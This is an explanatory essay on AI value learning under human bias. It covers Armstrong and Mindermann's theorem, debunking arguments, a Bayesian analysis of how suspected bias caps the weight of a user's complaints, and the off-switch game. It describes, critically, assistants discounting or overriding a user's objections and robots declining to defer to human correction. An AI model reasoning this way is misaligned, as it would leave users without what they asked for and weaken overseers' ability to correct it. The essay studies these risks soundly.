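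The assistant could collect better evidence by asking Ana in January to choose between $100 in June and $130 five years after that. If present bias shrinks every delayed dollar equally, she should prefer to wait, whereas if she cares less about money the later it comes, she should still take the $100. If she chooses to wait but then in June asks for the $100 instead, that rules out the simplest version of the explanation that she reasons well and values having money now. She might still reason well and value being free to change her plans as each month goes by. Further tests can eliminate particular explanations, but by the theorem, others with different reward functions will always remain.

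Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by using Occam's razor, which favors the simplest theory that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a given planner and reward function. Any pair that fits Ana must contain enough information to generate her policy, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for the policy alone. The programs for some absurd pairs are hardly any longer than that. In one pair, Ana values nothing and her planner just outputs what she does. In another, she values doing exactly what she does at every moment and plans perfectly, so she has never made a mistake.

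A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to record how strong each bias is and where it applies, for example why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. This part is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann argue for but do not prove.

Simplicity also can't distinguish a person's values from their opposite. Suppose a planner *p* and a reward function *R* together fit the person's behavior. If we reverse the reward function, so that good becomes bad, and have the planner treat every reward function as if it were reversed, the two reversals cancel out and the new pair predicts the same behavior: (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). The new pair is about as simple as the original, since the reversals add very little to the program. All four explanations below predict Ana's message.

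| What Ana values | How she plans | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|
| Money she can use now | Well | Releasing the money |
| Money for her old age | With present bias | Keeping the lock |
| Having no access to her money | By choosing whatever she values least | Keeping the lock |
| Nothing | By fixed habit | Neither matters |

These results depend on the programming language used to measure a program's length, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but rely partly on intuition to decide which languages those are. Their theorems also don't show that a practical system would infer that Ana hates having money. Its designers would rule that out, but they would have to rely on their own assumption about people, since nothing in Ana's behaviour excludes it.

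### Assumptions that data cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what people value or how they plan that nobody can deduce from behaviour alone. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no one can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise. People constantly make such assumptions about one another and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann think this suggests that people share some starting beliefs they didn't learn from observation.

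That agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, participants disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. So a model of Ana's biases will partly reflect the culture and personality of whoever built it. For similar reasons, Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that an AI can simply use a person's own assessment of her rationality, which may depend on how the question is worded. This is a reason not to treat Ana's account of herself as final, but the designer's account has the same weakness, and the designer has probably never met her.

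One possible normative assumption is that a person's values depend on how she reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Her aims in the two cases are opposite, but she calls in both. Someone who could follow her reasoning could tell the cases apart if they knew which parts of her thinking represented the cards and which represented Bob's behaviour. Identifying those parts in a human brain is itself a hard problem.

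Researchers have also tried to make weaker assumptions about bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* explains why assuming a specific bias is risky. A graduate student starts a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. If an AI instead attributes the missed deadline to a taste for short-term rewards, it may infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

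The researchers therefore trained a neural network to learn the planner from behaviour. They still had to assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that the person plans fairly well or that the AI already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. Under that last assumption, an assistant that knows Ana wants to pay her rent on time might notice that she often pays late and infer that she puts things off. It could then apply this inference to her savings. But the researchers acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks, so Ana's late rent may reveal little about why she wants her money back.

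Their results, from simulated agents moving around a grid, were mixed. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact method, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning. The researchers concluded that for the foreseeable future an AI would need some built-in knowledge of human biases as well as data.

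*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives a stronger reason to model bias. The researchers simulated people who were too optimistic, short-sighted or otherwise irrational, and had a program infer what each one wanted. The program could learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one if it had the right model of the bias. When it assumed that a biased person made only random mistakes, it could do worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guess.

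In a driving simulation, short-sightedness made drivers' preferences easier for a program to infer. Drivers who planned far ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their preferences, so the program learned almost nothing about what they wanted. Short-sighted drivers behaved differently depending on their preferences, and those who cared enough about speed drove off the road to overtake the car in front. In many of the simpler simulations, a program given the right type of bias but not its exact strength inferred preferences better than one that modeled mistakes as random.

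If Ana has present bias and the assistant knows it, the assistant may learn more about her values from her payday spending than it would from perfect budgeting. But Chan and colleagues could score their program only because they had chosen the simulated people's preferences themselves. They explain that with real subjects, an experimenter would have to infer the preferences used to check the program, and a wrong assumption about the subjects' biases would distort them.

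Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 still depends on assumptions of this kind. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) is about reward models, which learn to predict human preferences and which developers use to train other AI systems. One of its results is that the bias-free factors behind people's judgments can be identified if every person's reward function depends on all of these factors and no spurious factor influences everyone.

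Together, these conditions make the bias-free factors exactly those that everyone shares. If all but a few people cared about having cash at hand, the method would have to class that concern as spurious. It would do the same to any value held only by a minority, even if the mathematics is sound. If everyone had the same bias, the second condition would fail.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, found another way behaviour can hide bias. They consider a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results, while an AI sees the choices but not the results. Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal half the time, but the user fails to notice one good meal in five. The user will choose exactly like an unbiased person whose restaurant serves a good meal 40% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that if a bias distorts results in this fixed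 way, an AI cannot tell which of the two it is watching, however many choices it records. In their simulations, several classifiers did no better than chance.

They also show that an AI can detect some biases by intervening. People with confirmation bias discount bad results from an option they already think well of. If the AI makes that option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user will give up on it, while a user with strong confirmation bias will keep choosing it. In simulation, 16 to 27 rounds were enough to reliably tell the two users apart, but the same test can fail when the bias is fixed.

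Biechy and colleagues don't recommend doing this to real users. They consider even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive and want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes. They caution that detecting a bias is different from correcting it or making anyone better off. An assistant that sabotaged Ana's spending to see how she reacted would give her a good reason to complain, whatever it learned about her.

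### The economists' inner rational agent

Economists have a similar dispute about how to judge policies when people choose inconsistently. They had long inferred preferences from choices by assuming that people choose rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this assumption is often a reasonable approximation, but point out that people who fail to achieve a goal didn't necessarily want to fail.

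In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to keep choice as the standard without requiring choices to be consistent. They describe each choice by the available options and the circumstances, such as when the person chooses or how the options are presented. In their strict ranking, one option is better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

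Suppose Ana would choose the savings lock if asked in January, but cash if asked in the week after payday. Bernheim and Rangel's method would then rank neither above the other. To get a ranking, an analyst has to set aside one of the choices, and the remaining choice decides the result. Bernheim and Rangel would allow this if there was evidence that Ana had misunderstood what she was choosing, for instance by misreading the penalty for early withdrawal. The assistant has no such evidence about her message and knows only that she made a choice it didn't expect.

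Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise a more ambitious approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argue that behavioural economists often picture a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. In this picture, the inner agent has consistent preferences, but the shell distorts them when the person chooses. The economist's job is then to "purify" the choices of this distortion and recover the inner agent's preferences.

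They object that psychology gives little reason to believe in this inner agent. A cafeteria customer might take cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. She may know exactly what both contain and make no error of logic. Her desire depends on what she sees first. Better reasoning need not lead her to a fixed preference between the two, because she may not have one.

The same could be true of Ana. Perhaps she wants to save more when she thinks about being seventy and less when she thinks about her friends, and she would not settle on one figure however long she reflected. The assistant assumes that present bias hides the right amount for her to save, but in this case there would be no hidden preference to recover, and any figure the assistant produced would come partly from its own procedure.

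This criticism is weaker when someone has made a factual mistake. Fred wanted the diamond and picked the wrong box, and we can correct his belief about the boxes without assuming he has an inner agent with a complete set of preferences. Present bias is harder to correct this way because it concerns how much weight someone gives to the near future, and people can disagree about the right weight without being wrong about the facts.

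The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that researchers are also too quick to find bias. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), he gives the example that many people expect to see heads-heads-tails more often than heads-heads-heads when a coin is tossed. Researchers had regarded this as an error, because each sequence has a one in eight chance of occurring in exactly three tosses.

But people usually see longer runs of tosses. Four tosses can produce 16 equally likely sequences, of which four contain heads-heads-tails and only three contain heads-heads-heads. Someone who expects to see heads-heads-tails more often in a short run is therefore right, but the researchers had scored people's answers against a different question.

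An assistant could do this to Ana. If it asks which choice would make her richer at seventy, her request looks like a mistake, but she may be asking how to pay the garage by Friday. Gigerenzer's argument means that an AI that learned its bias model from published research could inherit the researchers' errors as well as their discoveries. The researchers can't be relied on to notice these errors, since people tend to have blind spots about their own biases. But the argument doesn't show that present bias is imaginary, and some smokers do want to quit.

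### Debunking whole classes of moral judgment

Present bias applies to choices between sooner and later outcomes, but evolutionary debunking arguments can call much larger parts of human judgment into question. According to these arguments, natural selection shaped some of our values regardless of whether they are correct, so we aren't justified in holding them. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) examine how such arguments could affect an AI's goals.

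A thought experiment about a pill illustrates the reasoning behind debunking arguments. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In a debunking argument, evolution plays the role of the pill. If the argument succeeds, it removes the justification for a value without showing that the value is wrong.

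Some philosophers use these arguments against particular values, such as retribution or the preference for our own species, and others use them against morality as a whole. Dale and Saad call all of this extremely controversial, and one common objection is that the arguments would undermine too many other beliefs. But an AI could change its goals in response to a bad argument as easily as a good one.

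Debunking arguments are easy to apply to an idealized target because full information would include facts about how people's values evolved. If people would give up a value after learning its origin, an AI serving their idealized preferences would disregard that value, even while they were still defending it. Dale and Saad add that the arguments could affect whose preferences count. An AI might disregard people whose preferences came from debunked beliefs about insiders and outsiders. It might also start counting beings that people had excluded out of an evolved prejudice, so debunking can lead an AI to consider new objections as well as dismiss old ones.

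In Dale and Saad's example of an AI going too far, its developers might train it on a plausible argument that people favour their own species because of evolved tribal tendencies. The AI could then apply the argument to other values with the same origin, including justified beliefs about the importance of friends and family. Suppose Ana wants her savings back to help her brother. An AI that treated family loyalty as a bias could discount her reason, and the same reason from any other customer, without evidence about how that person thinks, because the theory would apply to anyone with a family.

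Such an AI would also have to explain why the values it keeps are not distorted too. If natural selection distorted people's concern for their families, it may also have distorted the judgments the AI uses to choose a replacement. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolutionary explanations undermine the case for egoism but not the case for universal benevolence. An AI would need to defend a distinction like this before discarding one value and keeping another. It could not defend one against the most sweeping evolutionary arguments, because they cast doubt on every human moral judgment it might rely on.

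Developers can't easily prevent the problem by keeping debunking arguments from an AI. Dale and Saad expect a capable system with internet access to find them, and it might take the censorship as a sign that they were sound. Training it to accept every debunking argument would quickly corrupt its goals, but training it to accept only good ones requires examples of correct answers, which philosophers don't agree on. The AI might also apply the argument to its own training, since it would know that fallible humans had shaped its values.

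Dale and Saad conclude that an AI should err towards changing its values too little, and that people should be able to correct it when it does. They argue that responding badly to debunking arguments could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, whereas responding well wouldn't be enough to make an otherwise dangerous AI safe. Some widely held values are prejudices, and a cautious AI might preserve them for longer. Dale and Saad accept this because people can correct such mistakes later, as long as the AI hasn't done something irreversible.

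They suggest giving power to a "parliament" of AIs with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. As a test, they propose giving the members fabricated evidence that evolution explains why people think early death is bad. The members would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget. If the rules required unanimity, one vote against would block the killing.

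The proposal assumes that doing nothing is usually safer than acting, and Dale and Saad acknowledge that this fails in settings such as highway driving. It could also fail for Ana, whose money is already locked. If the parliament couldn't agree on whether her complaint came from bias, the money would stay locked unless the designers had made release the default.

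## How a complaint loses its force as evidence

If the assistant reasons in probabilities, we can use made-up numbers to calculate how much Ana's complaint should change its confidence that she would want the lock on reflection. Suppose it starts out 90% confident. If it is wrong, the chance that she complains in any given month is 80%. If it is right and she has no bias in the matter, the chance is 10%, perhaps because she has had a bad week.

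To apply Bayes' theorem, the assistant multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of a complaint under that hypothesis. The result is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for being wrong and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for being right, so the probability that the assistant is wrong is 0.08 out of 0.17, or 0.47. A second letter of complaint raises it to 0.88, so the assistant should then think it has probably misjudged her.

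Now suppose the assistant also considers the persistent-bias hypothesis, which says that the assistant is right and Ana objects because of a lasting bias. A biased Ana complains with probability 0.8, the same as if the assistant were wrong. Let *q* be the probability that she has this bias, given that the assistant is right. If *q* is 0.75, the probability of a complaint when the assistant is right is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.625. One complaint now raises the probability that the assistant is wrong from 0.10 to only 0.12, and no number of further complaints will raise it past 0.13.

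| Hypothesis | Before any complaint | After one | After two | After very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant is wrong | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.128 | 0.129 |
| It is right and Ana is biased | 0.675 | 0.840 | 0.867 | 0.871 |
| It is right and Ana is unbiased | 0.225 | 0.035 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

Ana's letters all but eliminate the possibility that the assistant is right and she is judging clearly, because in that case she would hardly ever write. The other two hypotheses absorb the lost probability in proportion to what they already had, 0.675 and 0.1, so nearly seven-eighths of it goes to the hypothesis that Ana is biased. A letter that should have made the assistant doubt itself therefore mostly makes it surer that she is biased.

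### Why repetition stops helping

The limit is easy to derive. If the assistant is wrong, the probability of *n* complaints in a row is 0.8ⁿ. If it is right, the probability is *q* × 0.8ⁿ + (1 − *q*) × 0.1ⁿ. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which simplifies to

1 / (*q* + (1 − *q*)/8ⁿ).

As Ana sends more complaints, the term with 8ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the ratio approaches 1/*q* from below. With *q* at 0.75, all the complaints she could ever send have a combined likelihood ratio of at most 1.33, whereas a single complaint had a ratio of 8 when the assistant did not consider bias.

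The result doesn't depend on the figure of 0.8, or on each month's complaint being independent of the last. Any record of complaints has some probability *L* if the assistant is wrong. If a biased Ana would produce that record with probability at least *L*, its probability if the assistant is right is at least *q* × *L*. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most *L*/(*q* × *L*) = 1/*q*.

Even a small suspicion of bias greatly weakens a complaint as evidence. The table below gives the probability that the assistant is wrong, starting from 0.10.

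| *q* | After one complaint | After two | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.88 | none |
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Once *q* exceeds one ninth, the assistant's starting odds of being wrong, the ceiling falls below one half, and complaints alone can never make it rate itself more likely wrong than right. The ceiling would be higher for an assistant that started less sure. With even starting odds, for example, it would be 0.57 when *q* is 0.75.

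The ceiling holds only if a biased Ana would complain at least as readily as an Ana whom the assistant has misjudged. If a biased Ana would complain with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8, each letter would be slight evidence that the assistant is wrong, and the fifteenth in a row would raise the probability that it is wrong above one half. If she would complain with probability 0.9, her persistence would eventually count against her. The first letter would still raise the probability that the assistant is wrong from 0.10 to 0.11, but the third would bring it down to 0.09, lower than before she wrote.

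Other kinds of evidence can get past the ceiling if they are much more likely when the assistant is wrong than when Ana is biased. Bare complaints don't meet this condition, however many Ana makes.

### A bias that everyone shares

The persistence of the supposed bias matters as much as its probability. Suppose the assistant thought that Ana's bias affected her in three months out of four, at random. Each complaint would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.625, or 1.28, and these ratios would multiply. Ten complaints in ten months would raise the probability that the assistant was wrong to 0.57, and twenty in twenty months would raise it to 0.94. If the bias is lasting, its improbability counts against the assistant's explanation only once, because after the assistant accepts that Ana is biased, it expects all her complaints.

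This also applies across people. Suppose 1,000 customers have the same lock, and the assistant wants to know whether it has understood what savers like them would want. If it thinks each customer independently has a 75% chance of being biased, it should expect about 625 complaints a month if it is right and 800 if it is wrong. With so many customers, those totals are easy to tell apart, so 800 complaints would convince it that it was wrong.

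But suppose the AI thinks that a single bias affects either all of the customers or none. Then it should expect about 800 complaints if it is wrong, and about the same number if it is right and all the customers are biased. When 800 people complain, the probability that it is wrong rises to 0.129 and no further, so their complaints together provide little more evidence than Ana's alone.

Some biases are widespread, so a thousand people can all be wrong for the same reason. Agreement among witnesses is weak evidence if they all read the same false report. But an AI that accepted one of the more sweeping evolutionary debunking arguments would have a reason to discount an objection whether it came from a single customer or the entire public.

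The assistant can also carry its diagnosis of bias into the next dispute. After one complaint from Ana about her savings, the probability that she is biased, given that the assistant is right, has risen from 0.75 to 0.96. Suppose the assistant assumes it was right about her savings, and applies the 0.96 when she later objects to how it has arranged her insurance. Even if it again starts with a 0.1 chance of being wrong, her complaints about the insurance can't raise that chance above 0.104. This is a mistake because it ignores the possibility that Ana was right about her savings.

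### Protest, silence and the witch trials

One way of dismissing complaints breaks the rules of probability. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* recounts an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their judges' reasoning in 1631. The judges took an evil life as proof of guilt, and a good life too, because witches try to appear virtuous. They counted fear in prison as a sign of guilt, but also held that a woman who showed no fear was guilty and putting on a bold front. Running away after being denounced proved her guilt, and so did staying, because they said the devil had kept her from leaving.

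The principle in Yudkowsky's title rules this out. For any hypothesis *H* and any evidence *E* that may or may not turn up,

P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) × P(*E*) + P(*H* | not *E*) × P(not *E*).

The probability someone gives a hypothesis today must equal the average of the probabilities they would give it after seeing the evidence and after not seeing it, weighted by how likely each outcome is. So if seeing the evidence would raise the probability, not seeing it must lower it. If the judges treated fear as a sign of guilt, they should have treated calm as a sign of innocence.

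In Ana's case, with *q* at 0.75, the assistant expects a complaint this month with probability 0.64. A complaint would raise its confidence that it is right and she is biased from 0.675 to 0.84. A month of silence must therefore lower that confidence, to 0.38. An assistant that became more confident of her bias whether or not she complained would be making the judges' error.

The rule also limits how much support a theory can gain from predictions its holder was already sure of. If the assistant is 95% sure that Ana will protest in the first week of the summer sales, her protest can hardly raise its confidence in the theory, but a week without a protest should lower it a good deal.

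Yudkowsky points out that anyone following a single trial would hear only one branch of the argument. Spee could see the whole pattern because he had heard so many confessions. Ana is in the position of the accused, since she knows how the assistant treated her letter but not how it would have treated her silence. Someone with access to many customers' records could compare how the assistant treats letters with how it treats silence.

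However, an assistant can appear to be making this error when it isn't. With the numbers above, a complaint from Ana makes the assistant more confident that she is biased and slightly less confident that it was right about the lock, from 0.90 to 0.88. If she stays silent, its confidence about the lock rises from 0.90 to 0.94, and it becomes less confident that she is biased. One of its beliefs gets stronger whatever she does, so its reasoning could look to her just like that of the witch trials, but neither belief gets stronger in both cases.

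Conservation of expected evidence therefore protects Ana from an assistant that violates it, but gives her very little protection if the assistant complies. The assistant with *q* at 0.75 always updates in the right direction, but it can't update by much.

There is a dispute about how strict the rule is. Dorst notes in *Rational Polarization* that people can often predict which way their own opinions will shift, and argues that this can be rational when the evidence is ambiguous, that is, when the right response to it is not obvious. Dorst still requires rational updates to respect the value of evidence, meaning roughly that a reasoner should expect to decide at least as well after learning something as before. Many complaints are ambiguous in this sense, so if an assistant's confidence tended to drift one way, that drift alone might not show that the assistant is irrational. But this exception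 wouldn't excuse the judges, because evidence was useless to them if every possible finding led to the same verdict.

### Mrs Stewart's cards

In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers* (2003), the physicist E. T. Jaynes considers a case with the same structure as Ana's, a report that a woman named Gloria Stewart guessed 9,410 out of 37,100 cards correctly. By chance she should have got one in five, or about 7,420, with a standard deviation of 77. Her score was more than 25 standard deviations above that.

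If chance and telepathy were the only explanations, the report would give telepathy a probability that begins with more than a hundred nines after the decimal point. Jaynes still didn't believe it, because the report could also have come from careless record-keeping, a hidden mirror, a decision to leave out her bad days, or plain fraud. He groups all of these as "deception", whether or not anyone meant to deceive, and supposes that deception is about as likely to produce such a score as real telepathy.

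Once the data have ruled out chance, the choice between telepathy and deception depends only on their prior probabilities. To believe in telepathy, Jaynes would have to think it more likely at the outset than all forms of deception combined, but he thought it less likely than any one of them. A more astonishing score would therefore make him more confident that someone had made a mistake or cheated.

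In Ana's case, the hypothesis that the assistant is wrong takes the place of telepathy, and bias takes the place of deception. The calculation is the same. Once her letters have ruled out the possibility that the assistant is right and she is unbiased, the remaining probabilities are 0.1 that it is wrong and 0.675 that she is biased. The assistant's estimate that it is wrong therefore can't rise above 0.1 out of 0.775, or 0.129. A more forceful complaint won't raise that ceiling. If she writes something so desperate that an unbiased and well-served customer would almost never write it, the estimate reaches the ceiling after one letter instead of several.

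Jaynes's example shows how *q* can become large without any one diagnosis looking reckless. He thought a reader could come up with perhaps a hundred kinds of deception that were not too far-fetched, and telepathy has to be more probable than all of them combined. An assistant trained on the literature on judgment can list many biases. If it treats fifteen of them as rival explanations for Ana's letter and gives each a probability of only 0.05, *q* is already 0.75. If researchers find bias too readily, as Gigerenzer complains, their error would then affect how the assistant treats every customer.

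Jaynes was probably right about Mrs Stewart, and he cites later work that supports the suspicion of deception. But he also gives examples where the same reasoning misled people. When Laplace was young, educated people dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as folklore. Many of them, including Laplace, changed their minds only after a fall at L'Aigle in 1803 left fragments for French scientists to study. Jaynes concludes that "a person may tell the truth and not be believed", even by people who reason consistently.

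This had happened to Jaynes himself when he and G. L. Bretthorst developed a way of analysing signals that improved the resolution by orders of magnitude. He thought people would have believed them at once if they had claimed a 50% improvement, but the real figure made them look like charlatans. They won the doubters over by giving away their programs, so that anyone could try the method on any data they chose. Ana can't offer a similar test, because her report of her own wishes is much harder to check than a claim about signals.

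The priors also come from different sources. Jaynes had reasons to doubt telepathy that had nothing to do with Mrs Stewart, since telepathy would contradict a great deal of physics. But Ana simply preferring to have her money now would not contradict anything so well established.

### When coherent reasoners move apart

If a human adviser also read Ana's letters, the adviser and the assistant could reach opposite conclusions without either making an error in reasoning. Psychologists long treated this kind of divergence as a sign of irrationality. In a well-known experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Each group came away more convinced of its existing view on deterrence.

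*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that ordinary probability theory can produce this result. In its example, a supporter gives a probability of 0.8 to deterrence and 0.8 to the experts' consensus being against it. The model assumes that studies usually find the truth when the consensus is correct, but come out either way with equal probability when it is mistaken, because researchers tend to find what they expect. Conflicting results therefore suggest that the consensus is mistaken. The supporter blames the unfavourable study on biased researchers, and her confidence in deterrence rises from 0.80 to about 0.88. An opponent who thinks the consensus favours deterrence sees the same results, and his confidence in it falls from 0.20 to about 0.12.

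Jern and colleagues also worked out when this can't happen. If the evidence depends only on the hypothesis in dispute, then two people who agree on how it depends must shift their beliefs in the same direction, however far apart they start. They can shift in opposite directions only if something else they disagree about also affects the evidence. In the death-penalty example, that other factor is the experts' consensus, and in Ana's case it is her supposed bias.

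Suppose the adviser and the assistant both start with a 10% probability that the lock is wrong for Ana, and both assume that if she is biased, she would complain in nine months out of ten. The adviser assigns a 10% probability to her being biased, while the assistant still assigns 75%. After she complains three times in three months, the probability that the lock is wrong is 44% for the adviser and 9% for the assistant.

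When the researchers simulated networks of this kind with randomly chosen probabilities, about 5% to 12% of trials produced divergence, depending on the setup. They say the experiments can't rule out that the people in them reasoned this way, but they don't claim that those people did. Similarly, an engineer who found the assistant and the adviser diverging could not conclude from this alone that either was faulty.

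### More data and the question of whom to trust

Results showing that enough evidence will eventually settle a question assume that people know what the evidence means, as Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) point out in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*. The statistician Leonard Savage gave a strong version of such a result, in which a Bayesian who doesn't rule out the truth at the start will eventually learn it, as long as the signals they see are informative. Acemoglu and his coauthors studied two people who watch the same endless series of signals but are slightly unsure how the signals relate to the truth.

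Both people learn exactly how often each signal occurs. But the same frequency may be possible in more than one state of the world, so they may still not know which state they are in. The economists call this an identification problem. They proved that any standard model in which people are certain what the signals mean can be changed, by adding a tiny amount of doubt in some form, so that the two people's beliefs remain substantially different forever. Whether a particular kind of doubt prevents agreement depends on its mathematical form. In one class of examples, agreement breaks down if people give relatively high probability to extreme errors about the signals. It survives if that probability falls fast enough as the errors get larger.

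After ten years of letters, the assistant and the adviser will both know that Ana complains in about 80% of months, and they will make nearly identical forecasts of how many letters she will send next year. They can still disagree about whether the letters mean that the lock is wrong, because she would send the same number if she were biased. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone can't determine the bias model, so a similar disagreement could remain even with a complete record of what she would do.

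Acemoglu and colleagues also explain why more of the same evidence can reasonably count for less. In their example, a university president has heard that a journal publishes only exceptional work, and is considering a candidate with three articles in it. Two more articles would make the president more enthusiastic about the candidate, but two thousand would make her doubt what she had heard about the journal. An assistant might similarly start to wonder, after Ana's hundredth letter, whether she writes out of habit. But the president can check the journal's standards by asking someone in the field or reading a few of the articles, while an assistant that only counts letters has no similar way to check why Ana writes.

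In the calculations so far, *q* was given. In practice an AI would have to learn how far to trust each person, and it might do so by comparing what they say with its own estimates. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, model people who judge news sources this way. These people never find out the truth about the issues they read about, so they judge a source's accuracy by comparing its reports with their own reasoning, which they know is imprecise but assume is unbiased.

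A small bias in that reasoning can have large effects. Suppose a reader's conclusions correlate at only 0.1 with the truth, and she knows this. Even a perfect source would then correlate with her conclusions at only 0.1. If she has a faint political bias, a worthless source with the same slant might correlate with them at 0.05, and she would conclude that it was half as accurate as a perfect one. In the model, such readers can come to trust slanted sources more than accurate neutral ones and become overconfident in their own judgment. Showing them a wider range of sources may not help, and can make the disagreement worse.

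An assistant whose estimates lean slightly towards saving could develop the same problem. It might judge Ana's messages and a bank's retirement calculator by comparing them with its own view of what she needs. Because the calculator shares its lean and Ana doesn't, it would come to trust the calculator too much and Ana too little. Like the readers in the model, it never observes the truth it is trying to estimate, which is what Ana would want on reflection. Gentzkow and colleagues find that their main results hold even if people allow for some bias in themselves, as long as they think it can only be small. An assistant would therefore need to take seriously the possibility that its own estimate is far off, not just slightly off.

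### Beliefs protected from refutation

Karl Popper objected to theories of this kind long before anyone put them into a computer. He argued that the psychological theories of Freud and Adler could explain any human action. They could explain a man pushing a child into the water to drown it as easily as a man giving his life to save the child. Their followers saw this as a strength, but Popper thought it was a weakness, because we learn little about behaviour from a theory that no behaviour could contradict.

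Later philosophers distinguished two ways of protecting a belief from criticism. In the first, its defenders add an excuse when contrary evidence turns up. The assistant would be doing this if it predicted an angry letter and then dismissed a calm one as a rationalisation. In the second, the belief itself implies that contrary evidence will turn up, as when a theory of repression predicts that patients will deny what they have repressed. The persistent-bias hypothesis is protected in this second way, since it implies from the beginning that Ana will object.

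A hypothesis can't make every outcome likely, because the probabilities it assigns have to add up to one. Suppose that in any month Ana will send an angry letter, send a calm one or stay silent. If the assistant says that a biased Ana sends an angry letter 70% of the time, only 30% is left for a calm letter and silence together. If a calm letter then arrives, the assistant can't claim to have expected it all along. It can make the bias hypothesis fit everything Ana does only by changing its predictions afterward.

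A belief that predicts its own denial doesn't break such a rule, and it may be true. People with a drinking problem often deny having one, and a friend who believed every denial would be little help to them. So a claim that Ana is biased isn't false just because it is consistent with her objections. Her objections add a little support for the claim by ruling out that she is unbiased and content, but most of the support has to come from whatever made *q* 0.75 before she wrote. A record of Ana making similar requests and soon regretting them would give the assistant some reason to discount her letter. But if *q* came only from the circular inference from her low savings, the assistant has used its own estimate to limit how far she can correct it.

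## When a discounted complaint is overridden

An assistant that has discounted Ana's complaint still has to decide whether to do what she asks. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known model of this decision. A robot is designed to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain whether a particular action would help or harm her. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off. She knows what the action is worth to her, although she can't write her values down for the robot.

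For Ana's assistant, keeping the lock is the action, and releasing the money takes the place of switching off.

If the human never makes mistakes, the robot loses nothing by waiting. She will allow the action if it is good for her and stop it if it is bad, which is also the robot's goal. Waiting is strictly better than the alternatives if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, so even a robot that was 99% sure the action was good would wait.

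The result changes once the human can be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and consider it irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. They also prove that a robot certain of an action's value has reason to wait for a human only if she never errs, because it would treat any disagreement as a mistake.

### Comparing error rates

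A simple case shows when the robot stops deferring. In it, the action is worth +10 to the human with probability *p*, which is more than one half, and −10 otherwise. She makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad.

If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10.

If it waits, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so the expected value is

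10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10(*p* − *e*).

The second is larger than the first only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, the probability that acting would be a mistake. The robot therefore defers only while it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than it would be if it acted.

If the robot is 90% sure (*p* = 0.9), acting is worth 8. Waiting is worth 9 if the human never errs and 8.5 if she errs 5% of the time, but only 6 if she errs 30% of the time. A robot that was 99% sure would defer only to someone who erred less than 1% of the time. The robot estimates both its own error rate and hers, so overconfidence in itself makes it less likely to defer, just as a low opinion of her does.

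Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) generalise this in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. They allow any beliefs about the stakes, and let the human stop good actions and allow bad ones at different rates. Their formula implies that the robot should wait if the harm it expects her to prevent exceeds the benefit it expects her to block.

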